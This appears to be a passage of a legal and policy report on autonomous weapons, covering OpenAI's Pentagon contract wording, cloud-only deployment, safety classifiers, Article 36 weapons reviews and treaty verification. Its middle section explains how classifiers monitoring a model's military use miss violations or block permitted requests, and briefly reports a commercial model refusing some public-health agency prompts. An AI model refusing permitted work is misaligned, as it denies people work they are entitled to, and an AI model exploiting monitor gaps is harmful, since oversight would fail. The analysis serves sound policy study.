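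OpenAI says its reference is static. According to its post, the contract refers to the relevant laws and policies "as they exist today", so use of its models must meet today's standards even if the government later relaxes them. When someone on social media asked what "applicable law" meant, Katrina Mulligan, who leads OpenAI's national security partnerships, replied that the company intended "the law applicable at the time the contract is signed".

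Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, argue that the wording OpenAI published does not freeze the law. "Lawful" normally means lawful when someone acts. Investors who want protection from later changes in the law, for instance before building a mine abroad, negotiate a special freezing clause. Such clauses would be pointless if ordinary references to law already froze it. The passage OpenAI published contains no such clause.

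They also cite *United States v. Winstar* (1996). Federal regulators had promised favourable accounting treatment to savings banks that took over failing ones, and Congress later abolished it. The banks had agreed to comply with "all applicable statutes". According to Howard and Versweyveld, the Supreme Court read this as a duty to obey new laws as they arose, so the clause did not preserve the old ones.

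Another group of cases concerns the government's power to change the law. In 1871 a railway gave a couple named Mottley free passes for life to settle an injury claim. Congress banned free passes in 1906, and in 1911 the Supreme Court refused to make the railway honour the Mottleys' passes. Howard and Versweyveld conclude that a contract cannot preserve old rules once new legislation changes them.

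The argument from freezing clauses and *Winstar* is strong, because it concerns how to read words very like OpenAI's. The railway case supports it less. The railway could not keep its promise without breaking a new law, whereas OpenAI is worried about a new policy that permits more. If the department had promised not to use a model for autonomous weapons, it could keep that promise under any looser policy, because the policy would allow such use without requiring it. The military had already used Claude under terms stricter than the law. So the Pentagon could have accepted a frozen standard, but the published passage doesn't contain one.

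Howard and Versweyveld doubt that a court would enforce even an explicit freezing clause against the government. The government usually owes no damages when its general public acts interfere with its own contracts, though revising an internal directive may or may not count as such an act. But OpenAI would mainly need the right to stop supplying its model, and it might keep that right even if a court awarded it no damages.

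The contract contains one date, in the sentence on testing. Howard and Versweyveld read that sentence as only describing existing policy. That seems too dismissive, because "must undergo" expresses an obligation and a description would hardly need a date. But the date helps OpenAI only with testing. The sentence on human control has no date, which suggests that the drafters left its reference open to later changes.

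The lawyers Howard and Versweyveld quote share their doubts. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a research institute, saw no real restriction beyond following the law and department policy, and noted that the department "can, of course, change its own policies whenever it wants". Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, increasingly thought the terms did not restrict the department in substance. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the US Army, agreed with an OpenAI employee who had called everything after "all lawful use" mostly window dressing.

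Mulligan's appeal to intention is the main reply, but it needs more support. A court would want to know what both parties meant, so OpenAI would have to show that the Pentagon understood the words the same way. OpenAI has not published the whole contract, so a freezing clause could exist elsewhere in it, though it would be strange for OpenAI to leave out the sentence that best supports its case.

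### "Intentionally"

On 2 March OpenAI announced an amendment on surveillance, which raises a similar problem. The original passage ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, but only in line with existing legal authorities. Fortune (2026) reported that some experts saw a gap because the law on large-scale analysis of Americans' data is unclear. Software can combine a person's location, purchases and searches, each harmless alone, into a detailed picture of their life.

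The amendment closes part of the gap by naming commercially acquired personal information. But it provides only that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance", and a second sentence refers to "deliberate" tracking. An analyst might load purchased location records from a million phones to follow the crews of foreign ships, when 20,000 of the phones belong to Americans. The model would then build a profile of every owner. Because the analyst did not intend to monitor Americans, the department could plausibly deny a breach.

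Amodei had described this risk in the emails to the Pentagon. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic feared that Claude might end up "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended". Because of the word "intentionally", the clause does not prohibit such accidental collection.

The word "intentionally", like "primarily designed" in the 1996 landmine protocol, makes compliance depend on what somebody intended. In a weapons clause, it would excuse System E's commander whenever the agent exceeded its plan, which is when a restriction is most needed. The word has a legitimate purpose, since without it the department would be in breach each time an American's name turned up in a foreign intelligence file. A clause could instead allow accidental collection only if the department deletes the data as soon as it notices.

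OpenAI also reports that the department ruled out use by its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, under this contract. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Altman wrote that such use would require "a follow-on modification". This limit is much easier to check because it depends on who has an account rather than why they use it.

### Whether a model in the cloud can direct a weapon

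Besides the contract's wording, OpenAI points to cloud-only deployment, its own safety software, cleared staff and its right to terminate the contract. Anthropic's terms were stricter, but it had hardly any means of enforcing them. Lin's order describes Anthropic's usage policy for the military as "a purely contractual limit". The company could not see the department's prompts or the risk scores that Claude Gov, the government version, recorded for each one. When Bloomberg News asked whether Claude had played a part in the Minab school strike, Amodei did not know, according to The Intercept.

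Under cloud-only deployment, the model runs in data centres, not on the weapon. OpenAI argues that its model therefore cannot power fully autonomous weapons, which would need it on board. That is true of a drone that must recognise targets after it loses its connection, but a model can also contribute remotely, as the table shows.

| System | What a cloud model could do | Does cloud-only deployment prevent it? |
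|---|---|---|
| A. Ship's gun | Advise the crew on when to switch on the automatic mode | No |
| B. Loitering munition | Help write the target profile before launch | No |
| C. Drone without a link | Recognise the vehicle during the last two kilometres | Yes |
| D. Target list | Propose the names | No |
| E. Assigning agent | Read reports and assign drones to targets | No, as long as the agent can reach the drones |

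System E needs a link only until each drone has its target. Simple software on the drone can control the rest of the flight, as in System C. Keeping the model off the weapon therefore does not prevent it from directing the weapon. The expert group in Geneva saw the same problem when it chose to describe components "operating together" wherever they are located.

### Classifiers, cleared staff and termination

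OpenAI's safety software includes classifiers, smaller models that monitor users' requests and the main model's answers, and can block a request. OpenAI says it can use them to verify independently that nobody crosses its red lines. A classifier could probably recognise a request to choose targets for armed drones. But whether the contract allows that request depends on facts that would be hard for a classifier to establish, such as whether a commander approved the plan or whether department policy requires human control in that case, because they may never appear in the text it sees.

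Rare violations are also hard to find. Suppose the military sends 100,000 requests a day and 10 of them cross the line. A classifier that catches nine of the 10 but also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest raises about 1,009 alarms, of which nine are real. If it blocks every flagged request, it stops about 1,000 permitted ones each day, the sort of unreliability that worried the appeals court. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude similarly refused some prompts from the CDC, the US public health agency. If the classifier only reports its alarms, somebody has to read them, and System E's drones may reach their targets before that happens.

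The published passage does not settle what happens when the safety software blocks a lawful request. OpenAI claims "full discretion" over that software, but the department may use the system "for all lawful purposes", so each side can cite the text. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a contract document that defined special models for national security as having "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says it rejected this wording in a draft, and the Pentagon denies that any active contract contains it. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation. The government blacked out the corresponding section of the 27 February agreement, so outsiders cannot tell what the parties agreed about refusals.

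Cleared staff could notice things that software misses, such as a commander who approves every plan without reading it. The contract papers obtained by The Intercept provide for OpenAI engineers to help the military install and use the system in "warfighting support settings", including the headquarters that run military operations. Their presence is useful for safety if they can also stop a use they consider a breach, but nothing OpenAI has published gives them that power. Secrecy rules might also prevent them from describing the problem to colleagues without the right clearance.

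Termination is the last safeguard and depends on all the others. OpenAI says it could end the contract if the government violated the terms, but it would first have to discover a violation, and few uses would violate a contract that permits all lawful purposes. In the case of System E, OpenAI could end the contract only after the strikes that justified ending it.

Anthropic's experience also shows the risks of refusing. Before the designation, Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it, and Trump threatened criminal consequences if Anthropic did not cooperate during the phase-out. As long as the appeals court's ruling stands, a company that cuts off the Pentagon risks losing other government business too. A company's threat to terminate its contract is therefore less credible than it would be between two private firms.

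### Google, xAI and the other suppliers

The Intercept sued for the Pentagon's AI contracts and received more than 400 pages. They show that in July 2025 Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI accepted similar agreements worth up to $200 million each. The four companies promised to brief the military on their models and to forecast the risks of their own products. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that this is a conflict of interest and that independent assessors should do the work.

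OpenAI's amendment of 27 February contains a section called "System Oversight", which the government blacked out entirely. The released papers on Google and xAI have no such section. This is only weak evidence that those companies accepted less oversight, because the government had not yet released their agreements for classified networks when The Intercept published its report in September.

By May, the Pentagon had added SpaceX, which had merged with xAI, and the start-up Reflection AI to its AI suppliers (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Hegseth's January order applies to all the department's AI contracts, so "any lawful use" is presumably the starting point for these too. At the 24 February meeting, Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. This competition weakens contracts as a way to restrict weapons, because a buyer who dislikes one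 company's clause can go to another company.

### What a statute would change

A statute would apply no matter which company supplied the model, and the Pentagon could not rewrite it. In 2023, Senator Edward Markey, Representative Ted Lieu and others introduced a bill that would have denied federal money for launching a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system that lacks "meaningful human control". Most texts that use this phrase do not define it, but the bill defined it as human control over the selection and engagement of targets and over the time, location and manner of use.

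Congress did not pass the bill. In December 2024 it adopted a softer statement of policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's nuclear decisions. A human action can be as small as turning a key, so this wording is closer to requiring human approval than to requiring the control the 2023 bill described.

If Congress extended the 2023 definition to conventional weapons, the definition would forbid System B, whose munition selects its own target vehicle, and System E, whose agent selects targets under a general plan. It would also forbid System A's automatic mode unless Congress made an exception for missile defence. System D would stay legal because it is not a weapon.

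Such a statute would also fill the gap in OpenAI's contract, whose prohibition on directing autonomous weapons applies where "law" requires human control. A statute that expressly required it would meet that condition, but only if the contract's reference to law includes laws passed later. If "applicable law" means the law as it stood on 27 February 2026, as Mulligan said OpenAI intended, a later statute would bind the department without becoming part of the contract, and OpenAI could not treat a violation of it as a breach.

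OpenAI needs a clause that incorporates later changes in the law only if they make it stricter. The clause could require the department to meet either the rules in force at signing or those in force at the time of use, whichever demand more human control. Lawyers would still argue about which of two differently worded rules demands more, for instance if the department replaced "appropriate levels of human judgment" with "good faith human judgement and care". The parties could reduce such disputes by attaching the 2023 directive to the contract and stating which of its paragraphs the department must continue to follow.

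## How compliance is checked: national weapons reviews and outside verification

If OpenAI attached the 2023 directive to its contract, it would know what the Pentagon had promised but not whether the Pentagon was keeping that promise, because most of the evidence would be in files that only the Pentagon can open. States that sign a treaty have the same difficulty with each other. Lawyers working for the armed force that wants a new weapon are usually the first to check it, and outsiders rarely see what those lawyers write.

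### What Article 36 asks

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires any party studying, developing, buying or adopting a new weapon to determine whether using it would "in some or all circumstances" breach the Protocol or any other international law that applies to that party. The duty also covers new "means" of warfare, such as equipment that contributes directly to attacks, and new "methods", or ways of fighting. The article does not specify who should carry out the review or what they must record.

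More than 170 states are parties to Additional Protocol I, according to Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, but far fewer have disclosed that they review weapons. Buchan still relies on a count of "fewer than 20" from The Strategist's *Keeping up with conflict*, a 2019 article that found only Australia and New Zealand on record as doing so in the Asia-Pacific region. The count presumably includes the United States and Israel, which review weapons without being parties, so at most about one party in ten openly does what Article 36 requires. Others may review weapons without disclosing it. States that only import weapons must also review them, because a buyer may not rely on the seller's review.

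The United States has reviewed weapons under its own policy since 1974, three years before the Protocol existed. The law of war binds it with or without the Protocol, so it has good reason to check whether its forces could lawfully use a weapon before buying it. But it denies that Article 36 reflects customary law, which binds states through general practice even if they have not signed a treaty. Israel calls reviews "the best instrument" for ensuring that it uses only lawful weapons, but it also does not accept that it has a duty to conduct them.

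Buchan argues that both countries must review weapons regardless, because the Geneva Conventions oblige every state to "ensure respect" for IHL. Buchan says this duty is narrower than Article 36, because it requires a check only before a weapon reaches the battlefield, and only against IHL. The difference would matter most if the United States wanted to stop reviewing weapons, since the Pentagon can withdraw a policy by itself.

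### From request to signature

For the *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews*, Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017) asked nine governments how they review weapons. The table gives four of the governments' answers and adds an entry for Australia from its Department of Defence.

| State | Who reviews | What starts a review | What the result does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | The defence department's lawyers | A new or "materially modified" weapon | No weapon may enter service without a review |
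| Netherlands | A commission under the Chief of Defence | A request from the service that wants the weapon | The minister's decision binds the armed forces |
| Sweden | A delegation outside the government, which picks its members | Agencies must report all weapon projects | Advises; the agency can appeal to the government |
| United Kingdom | Military lawyers from the three services | A new weapon, or a new use for a modified one | Gives formal written advice, which a second lawyer checks |
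| United States | Authorised lawyers in each military department | A planned purchase, at no fixed stage | Gives a legal opinion |

Suppose an army in one of these countries wants System B, the loitering munition. Reviewers first establish its normal or expected use, because Article 36 does not cover every possible misuse. If the army describes System B as an anti-tank weapon for open country, the reviewers need not consider what would happen if a crew sent it over a town. The office that wants the weapon can therefore influence the outcome of the review by how it describes the mission.

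The reviewers then look for specific prohibitions, such as the ban on blinding lasers, and find that none of them covers System B. Next they apply the general rules, including those against weapons that cause unnecessary suffering and weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, meaning that nobody can direct them at a specific military target.

American lawyers ask much the same questions, but targeting law generally does not decide the outcome of their reviews, because whether an attack hits a military objective depends on facts of the operation that nobody knows when the department buys the weapon. Leaving that judgment until later makes sense for a rifle, whose user will see the target. With System B, some of those facts emerge after launch, when only the munition can respond to them. If the reviewers leave targeting to the commander and the commander leaves the choice of vehicle to the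 software, perhaps neither will consider the bus.

Most of a review's practical effect comes from the conditions it attaches. The Dutch commission told Boulanin and Verbruggen that it had approved very few weapons without conditions. Buchan gives the example of an autonomous vehicle, armed with a machine gun, that distinguishes soldiers from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less accurately otherwise. Reviewers could give commanders a checklist that limits the vehicle's use to the circumstances in which it is accurate.

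Buchan also suggests that if engineers cannot show that an AI weapon is predictable, reviewers may have to demand direct human control at all times. A review can thus create a human-control requirement that no treaty contains. However, that requirement is only as binding as the instruction that imposes it, and an American reviewer generally cannot issue that instruction alone.

Reviewers may reject few weapons outright without being lenient. Dutch officials, for example, warn a military service early if its weapon is going to fail review, so that the service can withdraw the request or propose something else.

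Reviews can also apply to System D, which none of the definitions of autonomous weapons covers. Buchan classes Lavender as a means of warfare because it helps people identify whom to attack, so parties to the Protocol would have to review such software even though an officer makes the final decision. The United States reviews weapons and weapon systems but not means of warfare in general. The US Army definition that Boulanin and Verbruggen quoted in 2017 includes only components with "a direct injuring or damaging effect", and a list of names has no such effect.

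### Test data and software updates

Buchan gives several reasons why good test results may not be enough to show that an AI weapon complies. Its developers may be unable to explain why it performs well, or may have trained it on data that omits the places where it will be used. The weapon may also keep learning after the tests. An enemy can also disguise objects, for example by altering a school bus so that the software classifies it as a military transport.

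Even without these problems, the reviewers need a lot of tests. To be 95 per cent confident that System B mistakes fewer than one civilian vehicle in 200 for a target, they must test it on about 600 civilian vehicles without a mistake, because a munition with exactly that error rate would have about a 5 per cent chance of passing all 600 (0.995^600). To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 4,000, they need about 12,000 vehicles. At that rate, the munition would average one false match every 20 flights if each flight passed over farmland with 200 civilian vehicles. The tests also have to vary the vehicles, terrain and weather, because repeated footage of one vehicle reveals little about how often the system would mistake others for targets.

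Some reviewers may never see such figures. Germany asks for a statement on a weapon's reliability, but the Dutch commission told Boulanin and Verbruggen that it usually leaves reliability to the procurement process. That division of labour is harmless for an ordinary shell but matters for System B, because reliability largely determines what the munition hits.

Then the maker sends out new software, and the old results may no longer apply. States and scholars disagree about when a change makes a weapon "new":

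- Buchan requires a new review after a material change, such as altering defensive cyber software so that it pursues attackers into their own networks, but not after a change that merely makes a drone lighter.
- Britain's published policy, which Buchan quotes, requires one after "any change" in a system's use or capability.
- Australia's 2024 guide extends the review of autonomous weapons across their whole life cycle.
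- The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS recommends one if a modification has "a significant impact" on identification, selection, engagement or the expected effects.

If an update adds pickup trucks to System B's target classes, all four approaches probably require a new review. Their requirements are less clear if an update only loosens the match between sensor readings and profile, or retrains the software on new images to fix a fault. Under the December draft, whether an update needs a review depends on how large its impact is, so somebody has to test the update to find out.

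Small changes can also add up. If each of ten updates raises the false-match rate by a tenth, each may look insignificant, but together they multiply the rate by 2.6 (1.1^10), from 0.5 to 1.3 per cent. A clause can prevent this by requiring that each update be compared with the last version that passed a review, not the version before it.

Workload is another obstacle. Sweden's delegation was carrying out two or three reviews a year in 2017, and a single munition with monthly updates could require 12 a year. Reviewers could check routine updates with a standard set of automated tests and reserve full reviews for updates that fail, but the maker could then tune its software to those tests.

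Software that learns in the field may change without any update to trigger a review. *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025) uses cyber weapons, which also evolve, as a guide to when reviews should take place. System E raises a different problem because it can combine drones and software that reviewers approved separately. *Autonomous weapon systems* (2017), a discussion paper by the campaign group Article 36, argues that if a drone starts taking targeting instructions from a separate computer, reviewers should do a new review of the whole combination.

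Recent guidance mostly concerns when reviewers should ask questions and which ones they should ask. UNODA describes a 2026 SIPRI report on buying military AI, which treats procurement as the stage at which states conduct their legal reviews and specify how people and machines will interact. At that stage, a buyer can still insist on a recall link or a flight recorder. UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, has prepared realistic land, sea and air scenarios, each with questions about IHL. If reviewers used a common set of scenarios like this, the military service that wants the weapon would have less influence over which missions they consider.

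The ICRC's 2006 guide to weapons reviews advises reviewers to write their conditions into a weapon's operating procedures or the rules of engagement. This is still good advice for AI, but the guide was written long before anyone had to review a language-model agent. *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) records that government officials shared their national practice on autonomous weapons at a meeting in Geneva in March 2025. None of this guidance obliges a state to review weapons in a particular way.

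### One munition under three wordings

A legal review tests a weapon against the law, so a human-control phrase affects the review only if the phrase is part of the law that binds the state. In the United States, "appropriate levels of human judgment" is policy rather than law, and the Pentagon addresses it in a separate senior review. The campaign group Article 36 therefore wants a treaty to impose a duty of human control that national reviewers would then apply.

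Suppose three states have each joined a differently worded treaty, and each reviews System B. Their reviewers receive the same file, which shows a false-match rate of 0.5 per cent in good weather, no recall link, and controls that let the crew choose a class of vehicle, an area of up to 50 square kilometres and a flight of up to 30 minutes.

The first treaty requires "appropriate levels of human judgment". Its reviewer needs the manual, the training programme and a demonstration of the launch screen. A good reviewer would also ask trained crews to predict what the munition will do in several situations, to test whether they understand it. But the treaty does not specify whether choosing a target class, an area and a time is enough judgment over farmland with 200 civilian vehicles, so one reviewer could approve the munition and another refuse it without either misreading the treaty.

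The second treaty requires "control over effects", and the file doesn't contain enough information to check that. The reviewer also needs error rates for different terrain and weather, figures for civilian traffic, the warhead's blast radius, and a rough estimate of how quickly the crew's information goes out of date. The campaign group's paper suggests asking what else fits the target profile, and whether a commander can know enough about where and when force will be applied. It adds that a broad profile might require tighter limits on the area and duration of the weapon's use.

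Under this wording the reviewer would probably approve System B with conditions. If the reviewer accepts an average of 0.05 false matches per flight, crews may search areas with up to ten civilian vehicles (10 × 0.005 = 0.05). Accepting 0.2 would raise the limit to 40 vehicles. The treaty doesn't specify an acceptable average, so the reviewer has as much discretion as under the first wording. But here the reviewer sets a number, which a colleague or a parliamentary committee with access to the file can challenge.

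The third treaty limits each search to ten square kilometres and six minutes. The reviewer needs test flights showing that the munition stops searching within six minutes and stays inside the area, even when an enemy jams satellite navigation. The reviewer also has to check that the controls reject settings above these limits and find out who can change the limits. System B fails as delivered but passes once the maker caps its settings at the treaty's limits.

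Reviewers still have a little discretion here. The drafters may have forgotten to specify whether the six minutes begin at launch or on arrival, or whether five munitions launched together count as one search. The limit would also allow a six-minute flight over a crowded town. A reviewer could still object to that under general IHL, but would then have to consider the questions about effects that are explicit in the second treaty.

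| Wording | Main evidence | What the reviewer decides | Likely result for System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | Manual, training, launch controls | How much judgment is enough | Approval |
| "Control over effects" | Error rates, civilian traffic, blast radius | How much risk still counts as control | Approval for areas with little traffic |
| Ten square kilometres, six minutes | Test flights and locked settings | Only what the drafters left unclear | Refusal until the maker caps the settings |

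### How much outsiders can see

The other parties to each treaty would probably not see any of these reviews. The campaign group Article 36 (2016) points out that states have no duty to share their reviews, no international body oversees them, and there are no agreed standards for conducting them. According to ICRC commentary on the provision, other parties "can ask to be informed" about a state's procedures, but the answer would not reveal what the reviewers concluded about System B.

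Access to weapons reviews varies by country. Sweden's rules on public documents let people request decisions that are not classified, and New Zealand's official-information law may also give access to some records. The Netherlands restricts its reviews to government employees who need them. The United States classifies its reviews, although a foreign buyer may receive some information from them.

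Some of this secrecy is justified, because an enemy who learned from a review that System B fails in dust could time its movements accordingly. But a government could publish the legal questions, the result and the general conditions while withholding the performance figures. Without that information, outsiders cannot tell a demanding review from a cursory one.

The December draft recommends that states conduct reviews and encourages them to exchange "relevant practices" voluntarily. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign coalition, objected in March that reviews are already a legal duty under Article 36 and wanted the whole passage to become the basis for binding rules. According to Türkiye, the text on reviews contained "must" by September. *Modernising defence must respect international humanitarian law*, a critical article in The Strategist, describes Australia's safeguards as insufficient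 even though the government conducts reviews.

Inspecting the weapons directly would not solve the problem. In *Verification Is Possible*, Altmann (2024) acknowledges that armed forces would consider an inspection of their software far too intrusive. They could also load a different version soon after the inspectors left. Altmann concludes that nobody can confirm in advance that a drone cannot attack by itself.

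### Sealed records of each attack

Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, propose checking afterwards instead. Their treaty would require a person to select each target and order each attack, with narrow exceptions for defence against incoming missiles and shells. For uncrewed weapons, it would work roughly as follows:

1. The control station records what the operator sees, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and codes that identify the operator and the responsible commander.
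2. A program turns this record into a short code called a hash. Changing a single bit of the record would produce a different hash, and nobody can reconstruct the record from the hash.
3. A "glass box", so called because its design is public, stores the hash with the time of the order to attack.
4. A second box on the weapon separately logs when it fired, and receives the hash from the control station.
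5. Inspectors from an international organisation collect the hashes, while the armed force keeps the records.
6. If the organisation later questions an attack, the force hands over the record, and inspectors check that it produces the same hash.

The inspectors can also check that the order came before the shot. Altmann suggests waiting some months before requesting a record, so that it no longer helps an enemy, but not much more than a year. The organisation could pick attacks at random or investigate suspicious ones, such as an attack with a reaction too fast for a person or one by a swarm that would need an implausible number of operators.

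Random checks can work well if the force keeps complete records. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 attacks had no human order. An organisation that examines 100 attacks at random has about a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one of them.

Altmann expects the equipment to cost little compared with the weapons, because armed forces already record their remote attacks. A hash proves only that nobody changed a record after it was sealed. The record itself could be staged, and Gubrud and Altmann concede that proving a particular person gave a command is difficult. A force could also use unregistered drones without boxes, or claim that bombing had destroyed the records. Altmann accepts that the scheme needs further development and a systematic study of cheating.

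The records would be more informative about some of the test systems than others. For System B, they would show a launch order and a strike 20 minutes later, with no order in between selecting the vehicle. That would prove a breach of a duty to approve every attack. If the treaty limited area and time instead, the same equipment could seal the settings the crew entered before launch.

System C's drone destroys its own data recorder on impact. Altmann proposes that such weapons send their data to the control station immediately before the attack, but System C has no link for its last 72 seconds. The record would therefore show which vehicle the operator picked, but not whether the drone hit it.

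If armed drones carried out strikes from System D's list, and the sealed record included the officer's screen, the record would show the 20-second approvals and what the officer could see, but not what the officer thought. The scheme covers only uncrewed weapons, so it would miss strikes that piloted aircraft carried out from the same list. For System E, an inspector would find only the commander's approval of the plan, and the treaty would have to specify whether that counts as ordering each attack.

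### Hardware limits and incident reports

Inspectors can verify some physical limits far more easily than software. Altmann notes that a ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles would be best for verification, because bomb bays, guns and missile mounts are visible from outside. It is too late for such a ban, since around 40 countries already own armed drones.

Narrower hardware limits are still possible. If System B carried fuel for only six minutes, no software update could make it search for 30. But the munition also burns fuel on the way to its search area. At 100 kilometres per hour, a munition launched from 50 kilometres away would need half an hour to get there. A drafter who wants to allow long approaches but only short searches has to rely on a timer, which is usually software.

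Weapons tests can also provide clues about compliance. Gubrud and Altmann expect militarily effective autonomous weapons to need extensive trials that would be hard to conceal. But satellite photographs of drones over a test range would not show whether anyone was steering them, and developers can do some of the testing in simulation.

Incident reports provide evidence from actual use. The December draft says states "must ensure effective internal mechanisms" for investigating and reporting incidents that may involve violations of IHL. This wording is mandatory, but "internal" allows an armed force to keep the reports to itself. The Pentagon's findings on the Minab strike, for example, were still unpublished in late November.

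The treaties on landmines and cluster munitions go further. Gubrud and Altmann point out that parties must report on the banned weapons they are destroying, and that an independent group, the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor, tracks compliance. A similar group for autonomous weapons could collect wreckage, videos and witness statements. Its job would be harder, because an unexploded submunition is itself evidence of a banned weapon, while a crashed drone may have been under remote control.

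### Which wordings leave evidence

The ranking below orders the wordings by how much usable evidence each leaves, from most to least. It assumes that armed forces keep sealed records and let an outside body examine them.

| Wording | Evidence it leaves | What the evidence cannot settle |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A limit built into hardware | The weapon itself, if someone inspects or captures one | How many weapons the force used together |
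| 2. A fixed limit on targets, area or time | Settings at launch and the flight log | Whether the records are complete |
| 3. "A person must approve every attack" | The order, its time and the operator's screen | Whether the person considered anything |
| 4. "Control over effects" | Test results, traffic data and the damage | How much risk still counts as control |
| 5. "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | Manuals, training files and the review | What level was appropriate |
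| 6. "Good faith human judgement and care" | Mainly the commander's own account | What the commander believed |

Without sealed records, checking compliance with the second and third wordings depends on logs that the force can edit or withhold. An attack, however, leaves craters, wreckage and witnesses that the attacker does not control. One destroyed bus is weak evidence that the force lacked "control over effects", because accidents happen under careful commanders too. But if System B's munitions hit civilian vehicles on a third of their flights, the force would struggle to argue that it controlled the effects. "Control over effects" may therefore be easier to check than a precise time limit when enemies refuse each other access.

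### The case that adversaries cannot verify any of them

The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Altmann quotes, called arms control for AI-enabled weapons "currently technically unverifiable", though it also recommended looking for technical means of verification. Sceptics have good arguments. An update that takes minutes can let a drone attack without the human approval it needs today, so inspectors have no long build-up to detect. A state could also keep such software in the laboratory and have it ready for the first day of a war. Once war has begun, neither side is likely to admit inspectors or hand over videos from its control stations, and records released a year later would come too late to help an army that has already lost.

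States also have a strong incentive to cheat where autonomy matters most. Against an equally capable enemy, a force can lose its target or its own weapons in the seconds a human decision takes. If each side suspects the other of keeping an autonomous mode in reserve, even a government that would prefer to comply may prepare one.

Gubrud and Altmann reply that states regularly respect several bans that have no compliance measures, including those on blinding lasers and on bullets that expand in the body. This is only partly reassuring, because an army gives up less by forgoing blinding lasers than by slowing its air defences. Altmann adds that governments unwilling to oppose arms control openly have sometimes used doubts about verification as a pretext, which may be true but doesn't answer the technical objection.

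Gubrud and Altmann consider their measures sufficient for weapons aimed at people and at military targets without strategic importance, but accept that strategic weapons may need stronger ones. Even the first claim seems optimistic for a war between major powers, because nobody has yet tested the measures against a state that is trying to defeat them.

The sceptics' case is much weaker where the parties are not enemies. A country that exports System B can make sealed flight logs a condition of sale and stop delivering spare parts if the buyer withholds the logs. Allies who share a headquarters can examine each other's launch settings, and a parliament can demand its own ministry's reviews. A fixed limit would give each of them something more definite to check than "appropriate levels of human judgment".

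## How a fixed wording comes to permit more

A parliament that checks its ministry's launch settings against "appropriate levels of human judgment" has to know how the ministry currently interprets that phrase. Suppose the ministry's lawyers once advised that a crew exercises appropriate judgment over System B only if it can recall the munition. Ten years later, new lawyers advise that choosing the area and the time is enough. The crew may now launch munitions it cannot recall, which the earlier opinion forbade, although nobody has amended the text.

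### How lawyers read a treaty

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) contains the standard rules for interpreting treaties. Neither the United States nor Türkiye has joined it, but international courts also apply these rules to non-members, as customary law.

Article 31 requires an interpreter to read a treaty in good faith, giving its terms their ordinary meaning in their context and in light of the treaty's purpose. The context includes any agreement about the treaty that all the parties made when they concluded it, and any document from one party that the others accept as related to the treaty. The interpreter must also consider later agreements about the meaning, later practice that shows the parties agree on it, and other international law that applies between them.

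Article 32 gives the negotiating record a secondary role. An interpreter may use it to confirm a reading, or to choose one if Article 31 leaves the meaning unclear or produces an absurd result.

Later practice can give a text a meaning far from its literal one. The UN Charter requires "the concurring votes of the permanent members" for the Security Council's substantive decisions. On a literal reading, an abstention by any of the five would block a decision. But the Council soon began to adopt decisions despite such abstentions, and the International Court of Justice accepted that practice in 1971.

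The meaning of a general term can also change with ordinary usage. In 2009 the same court held that "comercio" in an 1858 treaty about a river covered carrying tourists. It reasoned that parties who put a general term into a treaty meant to last must expect its meaning to evolve. "Control" is also a general term, so if soldiers in 2040 commonly describe a commander as controlling drones that System E assigns, a court could give the word that meaning in a 2028 treaty.

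One state cannot produce this result alone, because the practice has to show that the parties agree. If Norway objects whenever another party fields a munition without a recall link, the practice shows that they disagree. But Norway can object only to weapons and launch procedures it knows about, and most states keep their weapons reviews secret.

### Legal opinions inside a government

A ministry can interpret its own directive without anyone else's agreement. In August 2002, lawyers at the US Justice Department advised that physical pain amounts to torture under an American statute only if it is as intense as the pain of, for example, organ failure or death. The statute prohibited "severe" pain, and Congress had not changed that wording. The opinion stayed secret until the press published it in June 2004, and the department withdrew it that month.

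The Pentagon's lawyers could write a similar opinion about Directive 3000.09, concluding, for instance, that a commander who approves System E's plan exercises an appropriate level of judgment over every strike under it. The duty to tell Congress about changes to the directive might not cover such an opinion, because it arguably changes only how officials read the directive. Legislators might then learn of the opinion only after a strike went wrong.

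### What Türkiye put on record

On 4 September 2026, shortly before the expert group in Geneva adopted its report, Türkiye explained how it understood the text. According to the United Nations transcript, the delegation had prepared its statement to give after the adoption but spoke early. The chair agreed to put the statement on the record and on the convention's website.

Türkiye read the references to control and human judgment as adding nothing to existing IHL. It also denied that they require "constant direct human control" in every phase of a weapon's use. This denial adds little, because the July draft already contained a similar assurance.

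The claim about existing law matters more. Türkiye understood every "must" to apply to each state only "to the extent of that state's own obligations", and pointed out that it has not joined Additional Protocol I. Its examples included paragraphs 31, 32 and 34. The ICRC paper places the prohibitions in paragraphs 31 to 34 of the July draft, so Türkiye's reading covers most of the strongest provisions in the text, unless the numbering later changed a good deal.

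Suppose Norway and Türkiye both launch System B without a recall link, and a bus appears. The Protocol's duty of constant care binds Norway, so Norwegian lawyers would have to explain why the crew could do nothing. Many lawyers also consider constant care customary law, which would bind Türkiye. But Türkiye denied that accepting the text meant accepting its formulations as settled custom, so its lawyers could still dispute how much the duty requires, and the same paragraph would then require different things of the two crews.

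### What such a statement weighs when the text is not binding

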